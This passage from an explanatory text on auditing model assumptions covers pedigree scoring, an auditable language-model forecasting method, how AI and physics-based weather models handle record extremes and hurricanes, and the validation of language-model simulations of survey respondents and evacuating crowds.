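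| Plausibility | The church mark makes the assumption speculative. | 0 |
| Choice of alternatives | They had a few, such as adding the 1824 flood by hand. | 1 |
| Agreement among peers | Several other modellers would have started in 1975. | 1 |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Few residents would have. | 0 |
| Analysts' views and interests | These hardly affected the choice. | 2 |

The average is

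$$\frac{1+0+1+1+0+2}{6}=\frac{5}{6}\approx 0.83.$$

Reviewers also score how much the assumption influences the result, from 2 for a local effect to 0 for an assumption that largely determines the answer. This assumption gets 0 for the largest floods. Kloprogge and colleagues plot the two scores against each other and call the area with low pedigree and strong influence the danger zone.

The average can mislead for the same reason as an average of NASA's grades. Two points for disinterested analysts can offset a complete lack of plausibility, even though a mistaken assumption can lead to the same flood damage whether or not the analysts had a stake in the result. Kloprogge and colleagues weight the criteria equally because they see no hierarchy among them. This suits their purpose of finding where analysts had room for judgement. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a town care more about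 whether the assumption is true, so they should look at the plausibility score separately.

Agreement among peers can mislead too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of mortgages using a correlation between defaults estimated from a short period of rising house prices. Many of their peers would probably have made the same assumption, so it would have scored well for peer agreement.

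The scores also depend on who does the scoring. In the Dutch trial, the group that discussed each criterion just before scoring it agreed more closely than the group whose members filled in their cards alone. Participants found it hard to score agreement among stakeholders because it depended on which stakeholders they had in mind. If one reviewer of the flood assumption raised plausibility to 1 and agreement among peers to 2, the average would rise from 0.83 to 1.17. Small differences between averages therefore mean little, and the written reasons are often more useful.

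### What these methods miss in learned models

These methods were designed for models in which people chose the assumptions. An auditor can read an equation, or ask an analyst why she chose a number. In a trained model, many of the assumptions are patterns that training fitted to the data. Suppose that most floods in the town's records came in winter. The model may then forecast too little water in a summer storm. No equation states that floods come in winter, and the builders may not expect the error. It makes little sense to ask whether their peers would have made the same choice, because nobody chose the assumption.

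Good documentation of the data can partly make up for the missing equations. If it gives the number of floods by season, size and river, an auditor can see, for example, that the model learned from only two summer floods. The model may therefore have formed a bad assumption about summer floods, but the documentation can't show whether it did.

An *ablation* can test for such an assumption. The developer removes one input or component, retrains the model if necessary, and measures how the results change. If forecasts of summer floods improve without the month as an input, the model was probably relying too much on the season. An ablation can miss the assumption if the model can also infer the season from temperature, because removing the month then changes little and the assumption remains.

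### Forecasting agents that show their working

A language-model agent can search the web for evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability. The prose may mention every relevant fact without showing why those facts support 35% rather than 55%. Cao, Du and colleagues built AuditForecast, a system that makes the agent show how it got from the evidence to its probability (*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, 2026).

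The agent starts with a standard quantitative model if one suits the question, records its inputs and assumptions, and calculates a base probability $p_0$. For a share price, this might be a formula that uses the current price and how much it usually fluctuates. The agent then looks for relevant facts outside that model. It checks that each one isn't already included in $p_0$ and doesn't overlap with another, and gives each a multiplier $LR_i$, above 1 if the fact makes the event more likely and below 1 if less. Ordinary arithmetic does the rest:

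$$o=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times LR_1\times LR_2\times\cdots\times LR_n,\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}.$$

The check for overlap matters because it can catch evidence that has been counted twice. In an invented example, an agent puts the base probability of a flood at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and gives heavy rain upstream a multiplier of 2. The odds become 0.5 and the probability 33%. If the agent then doubles the odds again for a rising stream, the probability becomes 50%, even though the same rain caused the stream to rise. A reader would struggle to spot this error in a prose forecast, but it is easier to see here because the report lists the two multipliers next to each other.

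Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026, 831 for two OpenAI models and 709 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On Polymarket, a prediction market, GPT-5.4 scored 0.134 when it searched and reasoned in prose, and 0.123 with AuditForecast. The market's prices scored 0.149. On Kalshi, another prediction market, GPT-5.4 improved from 0.103 to 0.087 with AuditForecast, while the prices scored 0.106. The other two models also improved on both markets, but still did worse than the prices on Kalshi.

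Much of the benefit seems to come from the base model. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, $p_0$ alone scored 0.098, and the multipliers improved this only to 0.094. This result is encouraging for share prices, which have well-tested formulas, but less informative about a rare disaster for which nobody has a good base model. In an ablation, removing the overlap check worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, but the test covered only 37 events, so the difference could easily be chance.

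Cao and colleagues also used the reports to examine how GPT-5.4 made its forecasts. For questions about share-price ranges, it used the same family of formula 92% of the time, but it varied in whether it estimated volatility from past prices, options prices or both. An auditor can enter that choice in a register. Another language model, judging with hindsight, rated 73% of the multipliers as having the right direction and 66% as about the right size, and found that the agent overstated effects more often than it understated them. The judge could also be wrong, so these percentages are estimates. The agent also left out some facts it had found. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove much of the market's rise on 22 April, but the agent included it in only about half of its forecasts for that day.

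AuditForecast's final probability comes from the recorded numbers, which is a clear advantage over an explanation that a model writes after giving its answer. But the report can't show why the agent chose a multiplier of 2 instead of 1.5, because that judgement still happens inside the language model. An auditor can at least change the multiplier and see whether the forecast changes enough to matter.

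### When an audit becomes a way to delay

An auditor can always find another assumption, so anyone who dislikes a result can ask for more auditing. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They cite a critic who saw a 2006 US proposal on risk assessments as an attempt to bog down regulation in the name of transparency. They also cite David Michaels's account of how industry amplified uncertainty about beryllium to delay stricter exposure limits. They still favour transparency on the whole, but none of their seven rules covers when to stop an audit.

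One way to limit an audit is to grade each assumption by whether it could change the decision. The invented town evacuates if the forecast is above 6 metres. If the forecast is 7.5 metres, an assumption that may have made it too low can't change the decision. To stop the evacuation, an objector would have to show that an error had raised the forecast by at least 1.5 metres. If the forecast is 5.5 metres, the use of the day's average level should be checked at once, because a peak 0.9 metres higher would reach 6.4 metres. Kloprogge and colleagues also rank assumptions by influence before scoring them, because time is always limited, and they accept expert estimates where a full sensitivity analysis isn't feasible.

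The town should also set a time limit of perhaps three weeks before the flood season and one hour once a flood threatens. When the time runs out, any open question stays in the register as disputed, and the town acts on the rule it chose beforehand. Anyone who wants an extension has to name the assumption, estimate how much the forecast would change, and say which action would change. These conditions should apply whether or not the forecast is welcome.

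The developer might benefit from a deadline by withholding documents until it passes. The town can guard against that by giving the lowest plausibility score to any assumption whose evidence it requested but never received.

Value judgements can often be graded the same way. If residents think a missed flood is much worse than a false alarm, the town might lower its evacuation level from 6 metres to 5.4, and a forecast of 5.5 would be enough to order an evacuation. It is harder to grade an objection to the question itself, such as a claim that the town should move the riverside houses instead of evacuating them every few years. Nobody can settle that in an hour with the river rising, so it belongs in the review before the flood season.

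## Testing a forecast outside the conditions it learned from

The first assumption in the invented town's register was that the town's records include floods as large as any the river can produce. AI weather models depend on a similar assumption, that past weather is a sufficient guide to extremes. Researchers can test this assumption more easily than the town can test its own, because the models forecast the whole globe and record-breaking weather is usually happening somewhere.

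### Good on average, poor on records

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs HRES, a high-resolution physics-based model. The physical laws in its equations still apply on a day hotter than any on record. A learned model relies on patterns in past weather, which may not hold on days hotter than any in its training data.

A good average score gives little reassurance about how a model performs outside the conditions it learned from, because such cases can be too rare to change the average much. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts for two times a day in 2020 across 244,450 grid cells covering the world's land outside Antarctica. That makes about 179 million outcomes, of which 162,751 were heat records, or about one in 1,100. If a model's squared error were ten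 times as large on those records as elsewhere, its overall mean squared error would rise by less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the records separately. They compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, in 2018 and 2020, though Fuxi forecasts existed only for 2020. A temperature counted as a heat record if it was higher than any in the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years that supplied most of the training data. A warm January day could therefore count. They defined cold and wind records the same way and took past values from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

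Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better at nearly all lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The learned models' forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely limited to values near each place's old extreme. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but by much less.

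### How the choice of score changes the winner

Scoring only the days when a record fell creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A model that forecast a record every day would never miss one, and the score would ignore its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and ran other checks that counted false alarms, and HRES still performed better.

Learned models also suffer from the way developers train them. Many are trained to minimise squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 36°C and a 20% chance of reaching 41°C, and the local record is 39°C. The average is

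$$0.8\times 36+0.2\times 41=37,$$

so a perfectly trained model forecasts 37°C and no record. HRES gives one possible outcome instead. Over 100 such days it might forecast 20 records, but if it can't tell which days they will fall on, only about four of those forecasts will be right and 16 will be false alarms.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in a follow-up, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on records in 2022. The table below converts some of their rates into counts per 100 records that occurred, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

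| Record | Model | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Heat | Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Cold | HRES | 51 | 49 | 43 |
| Cold | Aurora | 35 | 65 | 10 |
| Wind | HRES | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| Wind | Aurora | 10 | 90 | 6 |

Which model is better depends on how bad a miss is. If a missed heat record does $c$ times as much harm as a false alarm, HRES does less harm than Aurora when

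$$47c+99<73c+11,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad c>\frac{88}{26}\approx 3.4.$$

The figure is about 2 for cold and wind. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might set $c$ at 10 and prefer HRES, while a power company that pays heavily for every false alarm might set it at 1 and prefer Aurora.

This choice is implicit in the usual scores. One score covers only cases where a record was broken, so it ignores false alarms, and HRES generally did best on it. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that covers every case where the forecast or the outcome went beyond the record. When the two are equally far from the record on opposite sides, this score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. HRES did much worse on it than the learned models at longer lead times. A city that is worried about misses shouldn't choose its model by either score.

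If Aurora's forecasts consistently underestimate record heat, the city could also issue a warning whenever Aurora forecasts a temperature within a degree or two of the record. This works only if Aurora's forecasts are higher before records than before other hot days. Biegert and colleagues found that the models carried roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how well they were calibrated. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after a statistical correction, GraphCast outperformed HRES for every variable, record type and lead time considered. But both papers fitted the correction to the same forecasts they then scored, so they measured what each model could achieve at best. The city would have to fit its correction to earlier years, when it may have seen few records.

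### Forecasts that give probabilities

A model that gives many possible outcomes avoids the averaging problem. In the example above, a good one would put a fifth of its forecasts near 41°C. But Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because the models learn from the same history.

For heat, the evidence so far goes against that expectation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records over land in 2022. The ensemble is a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score for whether a record would be broken was 24% better than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending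 on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

Much of that gap arose because the ensemble's forecasts were too close together. When Wessel and colleagues corrected the ensemble with a standard statistical method, only 9–16% of records lay above all its forecasts, though the learned models still had better Brier scores. Weather services usually apply a similar correction, so comparing the learned models with the raw ensemble overstates their advantage.

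The result also depends on which data are treated as the true weather. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models lost most of their advantage when measured against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble did better at some lead times. When Wessel and colleagues used readings from 5,778 weather stations instead, the learned models were ahead again, by 7–10% at three days and 16–19% at three and a half days. The station readings are probably the best evidence of the three, since the developers didn't train either model directly on them.

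This is good evidence that probabilistic models can forecast local heat records, but weaker evidence that they can forecast weather unlike anything they learned from. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and so already be in the model's training data. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

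### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

A more direct test is to remove extreme events from the training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. Others lacked those storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

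All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong storms from anywhere couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms. A buyer who looked only at average skill would have had no reason to prefer the version trained on the full data. The versions differed only in their training data, so the comparison also separates the effect of the missing storms from the general difficulty of forecasting Category 5 storms.

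The results were more hopeful when the training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean. FourCastNet then showed some ability to learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another. This fits with a case that Zhang and colleagues mention, in which GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For an agency, an event that no region has seen may therefore be more worrying than one that is new only to its own region.

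The test was severe because FourCastNet had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5. A model in use today has been trained on many Category 5 storms and would have less far to extrapolate. The test also covered only one model, which gave a single forecast rather than probabilities. It shows that this failure can happen, but not how far beyond its training data a newer model could forecast.

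### What hurricane forecasts add

The best evidence for the learned models comes from hurricanes, because the National Hurricane Center scores every forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues compared models on the same set of Atlantic forecasts from 2025. Google DeepMind's 48-hour forecasts of a storm's position were off by 41.4 nautical miles on average, compared with 49.2 for the official forecast and 65.2 for ECMWF's physics-based model. At five days, the official forecast was slightly better than DeepMind's. DeepMind's 48-hour forecasts of wind speed were off by 12.3 knots on average, compared with 13.1 for the official forecast and 15.5 for HAFS, a regional physics-based model run by NOAA.

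The results in the eastern Pacific were more mixed. DeepMind had the most accurate track forecasts from two days onwards, but HAFS was better on wind speed four and five days ahead. At five days, its average error was 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 for DeepMind, though the five-day comparison used only 49 forecasts. For 2026, Local 10 reports that DeepMind is ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans, based on interim figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. The Center published its review of 2025 in March 2026, so its own scores for 2026 are probably some months away.

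ECMWF's learned model did much worse on intensity. In 2025 it beat ECMWF's physics-based model on track but had essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Global weather data come in cells about 28 kilometres wide, which are too coarse to capture a hurricane's peak winds, so a model trained only on those data learns to predict winds that are too weak. DeepMind trained its model on those data and on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. An agency therefore can't assume that one learned model will share another's strengths.

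Alet and colleagues, who include DeepMind staff and Center forecasters, also tested the model carefully. They finalised its design using storms from 2022, then retrained it for each test year on data up to the end of the previous year. In 2023 and 2024, its five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 kilometres for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This shows that the model can forecast new storms, but its training data included many strong hurricanes, so these results don't show how it would handle a storm stronger than any in that data.

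### Using both kinds of model

Weather services can use both learned and physics-based models. Some of the Center's combined forecasts now include DeepMind's model alongside physics-based ones, and Alet and colleagues found that adding it substantially improved a weighted average of models. ECMWF also runs both kinds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites a 2025 ECMWF newsletter announcing that an ensemble version of its learned model had become operational. The learned models still depend on physics. DeepMind's starts each forecast from ECMWF's analysis of the current atmosphere, which combines observations with a physics-based model.

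Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models tended to make mistakes on the same records, perhaps because they had learned from the same data, so averaging three of them offers less protection than it seems. Weights based on performance on ordinary days can also make the average misleading on extreme ones. Suppose a service gives a learned model a weight of 0.8 because it did better on a thousand ordinary days. On an extreme day the learned model forecasts 38°C, the physics-based model forecasts 43°C, and the average is 39°C. The average hides most of the physics-based model's warning on the day the service is most likely to need it. For extremes, forecasters should see the separate forecasts as well as the average.

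### Writing a rule for each type of event

An agency can turn these tests into a procedure by listing the events that matter to its decisions, then holding out data that resemble them. The agency (or the developer) removes the most recent years from training to test how the model handles next year's storms, or the strongest storms to test how it handles stronger ones. Removing random days would be a poor test, because the model could be trained on Monday's weather and tested on Tuesday's, in the same storm. After the test, the developer should retrain the model on all the data so that the version in use has also learned from the strongest storms.

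Many agencies can't retrain a model, and Physics World quotes Zhang as saying that big technology companies don't make some of the newest models public. An agency that can obtain a model's forecasts can still score them, as Zhang and colleagues did, on records set after the training period ended.

The agency then scores each type of event separately, based on its own judgement of how bad a miss would be, and writes a rule for each. The rules below are rough examples for an invented agency.

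| Task | Evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday temperature | Zhang and colleagues found GraphCast and Fuxi better than HRES on average. | Use the learned model first. |
| Hurricane track, up to three days | Cangialosi and colleagues found DeepMind's model ahead of the official Atlantic forecast in 2025. | Give it the largest weight in the average. |
| Hurricane wind speed, four to five days, eastern Pacific | The same review put HAFS ahead. | Start from HAFS. |
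| Record heat, single forecast | GraphCast missed 70% of records in the test by Biegert and colleagues. | A forecast below the record never cancels a warning. |
| Record heat, probabilities | Wessel and colleagues found the learned models better in 2022. | Warn at a fixed probability, and check it against local stations each year. |
| A storm stronger than any in training | FourCastNet failed when Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms. | The learned model may raise an alarm but not lower one. |

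A fire agency would need similar rules for winds stronger than those in a fire-spread model's data.

The hardest part is knowing which rule applies. A duty officer can't know in advance whether tomorrow will break a record, and a learned model that rarely forecasts temperatures above those in its training data may predict an ordinary hot day. So the stricter rule should depend on something the officer can check beforehand. The agency might apply it whenever any model, of either kind, forecasts a temperature within two degrees of the local record or above it, or whenever the sea is warmer than at any time in the training data. This will sometimes treat an ordinary day as extreme, but the agency can count how often that happens and adjust the trigger between seasons.

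### Too few of the worst events

Tests on extremes contain fewer independent events than their sample sizes suggest. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells for days, so the 162,751 heat records of 2020 came from a smaller number of separate events. Zhang and colleagues note this problem. Biegert and colleagues say their own confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the scores as independent across time and space.

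With the worst storms the shortage is obvious. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total on record. Suppose a model had given adequate warning of all three. By the formula used earlier for Drug A, the agency could claim with 95% confidence only that the model's success rate on such storms is at least

$$0.05^{1/3}\approx 37\%.$$

To claim 90%, it would need 29 such storms without a failure. Even at 2025's unusually high rate, that would take about ten years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

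Simulated storms can fill part of the gap. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes to the storm's starting conditions that would make it more dangerous. One version turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. Its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and lower pressure usually means a stronger storm. They found similar storms when they started from four other hurricanes.

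Nobody can check a simulated storm against what happened, and it is only as plausible as the model that produced it. A good score on it shows that two models agree, but both could be wrong. A bad score is more useful. If a learned model starts from the altered conditions and none of its thousand forecasts comes close to the simulated storm, then either the storm is unrealistic or the model can't produce one that strong. Until meteorologists have worked out which, the agency shouldn't take a mild forecast from that model as a reason to stand down.

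## Checking simulations of people run on language models

A flood warning only helps if people act on it, so an agency with a good flood forecast still has to predict what residents will do. Some researchers now do this by having a language model play each resident. These simulations are harder to test than weather models, because no agency can stage a real emergency to check whether the simulated residents behave like real ones.

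### How a language model plays a person

The simplest simulations imitate surveys. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built one to test the idea and describes it in *Methodology* (2026). It made a "digital twin" of each of several thousand people who had taken its surveys by giving a language model a profile of the person and having it answer the survey in that person's place. Pew then weighted and added up the answers, as it would for real respondents. Researchers call such a set of simulated answers a *silicon sample*.

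*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulation of the crowd at a university's graduation ceremony. Each simulated person, or *agent*, has a persona with a role and any mobility needs, and belongs to a group of friends or relatives. The agent receives official announcements, messages from its group and information about its surroundings. A language model, GPT-4.1, then generates the agent's next destination and its messages to other agents. Rule-based software moves the agent through the stadium and slows it down in a crowd. Some simulations also give agents a memory, including the one in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which models people fleeing a moving threat in a public square. The modeller summarises the agents' behaviour as a number, such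 as the time by which 80% of them have left.

The modeller has to choose every part of the configuration. The survey choices below come mostly from *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025). Simulating a crowd also requires choices about memory, contact and setting.

| Part | Choices |
|---|---|
| Model | Which model and version, and whether to train it further on human answers |
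| Randomness and effort | The temperature (how much the model varies its answers) or the amount of reasoning |
| Persona | Which facts about the person to include, and whether to write them as prose, a list or a table |
| Questions | One at a time or all at once, with or without definitions |
| Memory and contact | What agents remember, and who can message whom |
| Setting | The layout, the exits, the wording of announcements and the number of agents |
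| Runs | One run or several, on one model or several |
| Scoring | Raw or rescaled answers, and which total to report |

### How much the configuration matters

Cummins ran two studies to measure this. The first used 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 with nine models, varying the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of personal information and how the questions were presented, for a total of 252 configurations.

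The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 in the real data, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across configurations. GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1 came very close, at 0.24, but raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18 and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. The configurations were also poor at ranking people, with correlations between simulated and real scores of at most 0.40 on one questionnaire and 0.22 on the other. Those that ranked people better tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the questionnaires.

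With only 85 people, the real correlation is uncertain too. Cummins repeatedly split the people into halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the silicon samples, so an average configuration did about as well as 42 real people. On average, 45% of configurations beat the human half, but in 99.7% of the splits at least one did, so anyone who chooses a configuration after seeing the results will almost always find one that seems better than real people. The seven best configurations also contained little or no personal information, which is odd if their accuracy came from simulating individuals.

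The second study re-examined a well-known result. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues had used answers to an American election survey to test GPT-3. They gave the model all but one of a person's answers, on subjects such as church attendance, party and vote, and asked it to predict the missing one. They then measured how strongly each pair of items went together, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The test was whether pairs with a strong association among real people also had one in the simulated data:

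$$r=\operatorname{corr}\left(V^{\text{human}},\,V^{\text{simulated}}\right).$$

Argyle and colleagues' own sample had a correlation of $r=.72$. Cummins repeated the procedure on 500 of the respondents with 66 configurations. Thirteen produced too few usable answers because some models refused to guess a person's race, gender or age. Correlations for the other 53 ranged from $r=.23$ to $r=.84$, with a median of .58. Dropping the race, gender and age items made all 66 configurations usable and widened the range to between .01 and .86.

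A company selling simulated respondents could therefore report .84 and a critic .23 from the same survey, each using a configuration that most researchers would find defensible. They could also choose which kind of score to report. Cummins also measured the average gap between the simulated and real data in the size of the associations, and on that measure the configuration that scored .84 did worse than Argyle and colleagues' sample (.09 compared with .05). The .84 also rests on fewer than 100 complete respondents, since no configuration with at least 100 scored above .78.

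Cummins suggests using part of the human data to choose a configuration and the rest to test it. In the election study, the chosen configuration held up fairly well, scoring 0.88 on the first half of the data and 0.80 on the second. In the questionnaire study, the best configuration on the first half failed on the second. It gave a correlation of 0.169 on the first half (the real figure was 0.165) but −0.02 on the second (the real figure was 0.357). Samples of about 42 people are probably too small for splitting the data this way.

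Cummins warns against assuming that these results carry over to agents that interact. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found a similar problem with interacting agents. They had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff, and only the format changed, from prose to a list or a table. This shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by one point. A modeller therefore can't tell from one model which choices matter in another.

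### A graduation ceremony

Li and colleagues worked for 16 months, from May 2024, with a university's emergency team, apparently at Carnegie Mellon, their own university. They interviewed the planners, built a simulation, showed it to them, and rebuilt it five times in response to their criticism.

The first version had 100 agents who read a lockdown announcement and spread rumours online. The planners cared about rumours but doubted that anyone could check the results, because much of the real conversation happens in private channels. The team switched to simulating the evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year in full view. When the planners saw a version with 500 agents, they immediately pointed out that it lacked aisles, volunteer coordinators and people with disabilities. By April 2025 there were 3,000 agents in a realistic stadium. One planner noticed that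 congestion formed well before the exits, at points where students heading for distant exits ran into each other. The team used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for that year's ceremony.

In May the researchers and planners watched the actual ceremony. More than half the crowd were relatives and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The simulation had no relatives, so Li and colleagues added them, bringing the total to nearly 13,000 agents. In June the planners agreed that the simulation matched an ordinary ceremony, and they then felt able to simulate severe weather and a bomb threat.

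In the severe-weather scenario, moving the coordinators made little difference, but opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the agents by 23%. The planners sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review and changed two procedures straight away. Coordinators now learn to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is in one place, and the evacuation procedure now differs by type of emergency.

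Li and colleagues call this progression a "trust bootstrap", in which trust earned on a familiar event extends to a new one. In practice, people trusted the simulation before some of the evidence was available. The volunteers trained with recordings from a simulation that left out more than half of the crowd. The researchers also used the May ceremony to decide what to add to the simulation, and then to test the result. By the FDA's definition, data used this way are tuning data, and the next year's ceremony would have been a better test. In the simulation's favour, the planners also compared it with their experience of earlier ceremonies.

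### From ordinary days to emergencies

Suppose two configurations of a simulation both have the crowd leave a stadium in 20 minutes on an ordinary day, as the real crowd does. When the agents hear of a bomb, those in the first configuration go to the nearest exit and are out in 14 minutes, while those in the second look for their families first and take 35. Data from the ordinary day can't show which configuration is right, because nobody was in danger.

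If the simulation matches how people behave on an ordinary day, that supports conclusions based on what an ordinary day shares with an emergency, such as the width of the exits and where families sit. The finding about the northwest exit depends largely on these features, since the planners attributed its effect to nearby congestion. The new procedures for bomb threats depend more on how frightened people behave, which nobody observed. The procedures may still be sensible, and they are easy to reverse, but the simulation is weak evidence that they will work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency and didn't test whether the changes improve safety.

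More elaborate personas don't fill this gap. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026), neurotic agents were more prone to panic and conscientious ones followed instructions more consistently. A language model could produce this pattern from the meanings of "neurotic" and "conscientious" alone, so the result is little help in estimating how many people in a real crowd would panic. The paper leaves comparison with real evacuations to future work.

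Simulated survey answers can be tested directly, because pollsters can ask real people the same questions. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared its digital twins, run on Claude Opus 4.6, with real respondents on nearly 300 questions. The average error was 12 percentage points, and it was above 15 points on about 28% of the questions. Pew's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) found that the twins missed a shift in opinion. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' figure was 46% both times, close to the real figure from early 2025. The twins were accurate for Democrats, whose views had hardly changed, but off by as much as 19 points for Republicans, whose views had changed more.

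The twins also did badly on some older subjects, so a familiar topic doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of them answered that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real adults. Pew ran the model at low reasoning effort, and a different model might do better overall but would probably fail on different questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each got right to within five points, and the two lists differ.

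In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report a clearer difference in accuracy between familiar and new topics. Their twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the study through Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in whether twins can replace respondents. Pew's twins missed Trump's approval by 9 and 12 points. The gap between the two groups' results may be another effect of how the twins were configured, though the groups may also have polled at different times.

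Simulations have done better at comparing options. Cummins cites work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's estimates of 476 effects from survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, though the estimates tended to be too large. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that ranked personal-care products by how much people wanted to buy them, with about 90% of the reliability people show when they answer twice. A firm that sells the method developed it with Colgate-Palmolive, so an independent replication would be useful. An agency might reasonably trust a simulated ranking of two leaflets more than a simulated percentage.

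*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that simulated answers can be right question by question and still misrepresent which attitudes occur together. If 30% of a town's households have no car and 30% distrust official warnings, officers may need to visit anywhere from 30% to 60% of households, depending on how much the two groups overlap. For this reason, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues for choosing a test that suits the intended use. The town would need to test the simulated overlap as well as the two percentages.

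### The policies nobody chose

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) stresses a problem that better surveys won't solve. A city that opens the northwest exit can't see how the same evacuation would have gone with it closed, so it can't directly observe the difference the simulation predicts. Similarly, the child-welfare agency couldn't see what would have happened to the children it protected if it hadn't intervened.

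A randomized experiment can sometimes test a simulation's predictions. For example, a city can send one warning text to a random half of its households and a different text to the rest, then compare the real difference in responses with the simulated one. It can't run such an experiment on its only stadium or on a law that applies to everyone.

Luo and colleagues also worry about misuse, since a simulation that finds the weak points in an evacuation could help an attacker. They propose three preconditions for using simulations in policy.

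1. *Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.* The historical data on such groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a model can match the data and repeat the discrimination. Luo and colleagues want developers to check the results against what the communities themselves report, to collect data with their participation, and to state which differences within the group the model can't capture. Otherwise the simulation shouldn't cover that group, and the policy record should say so prominently.
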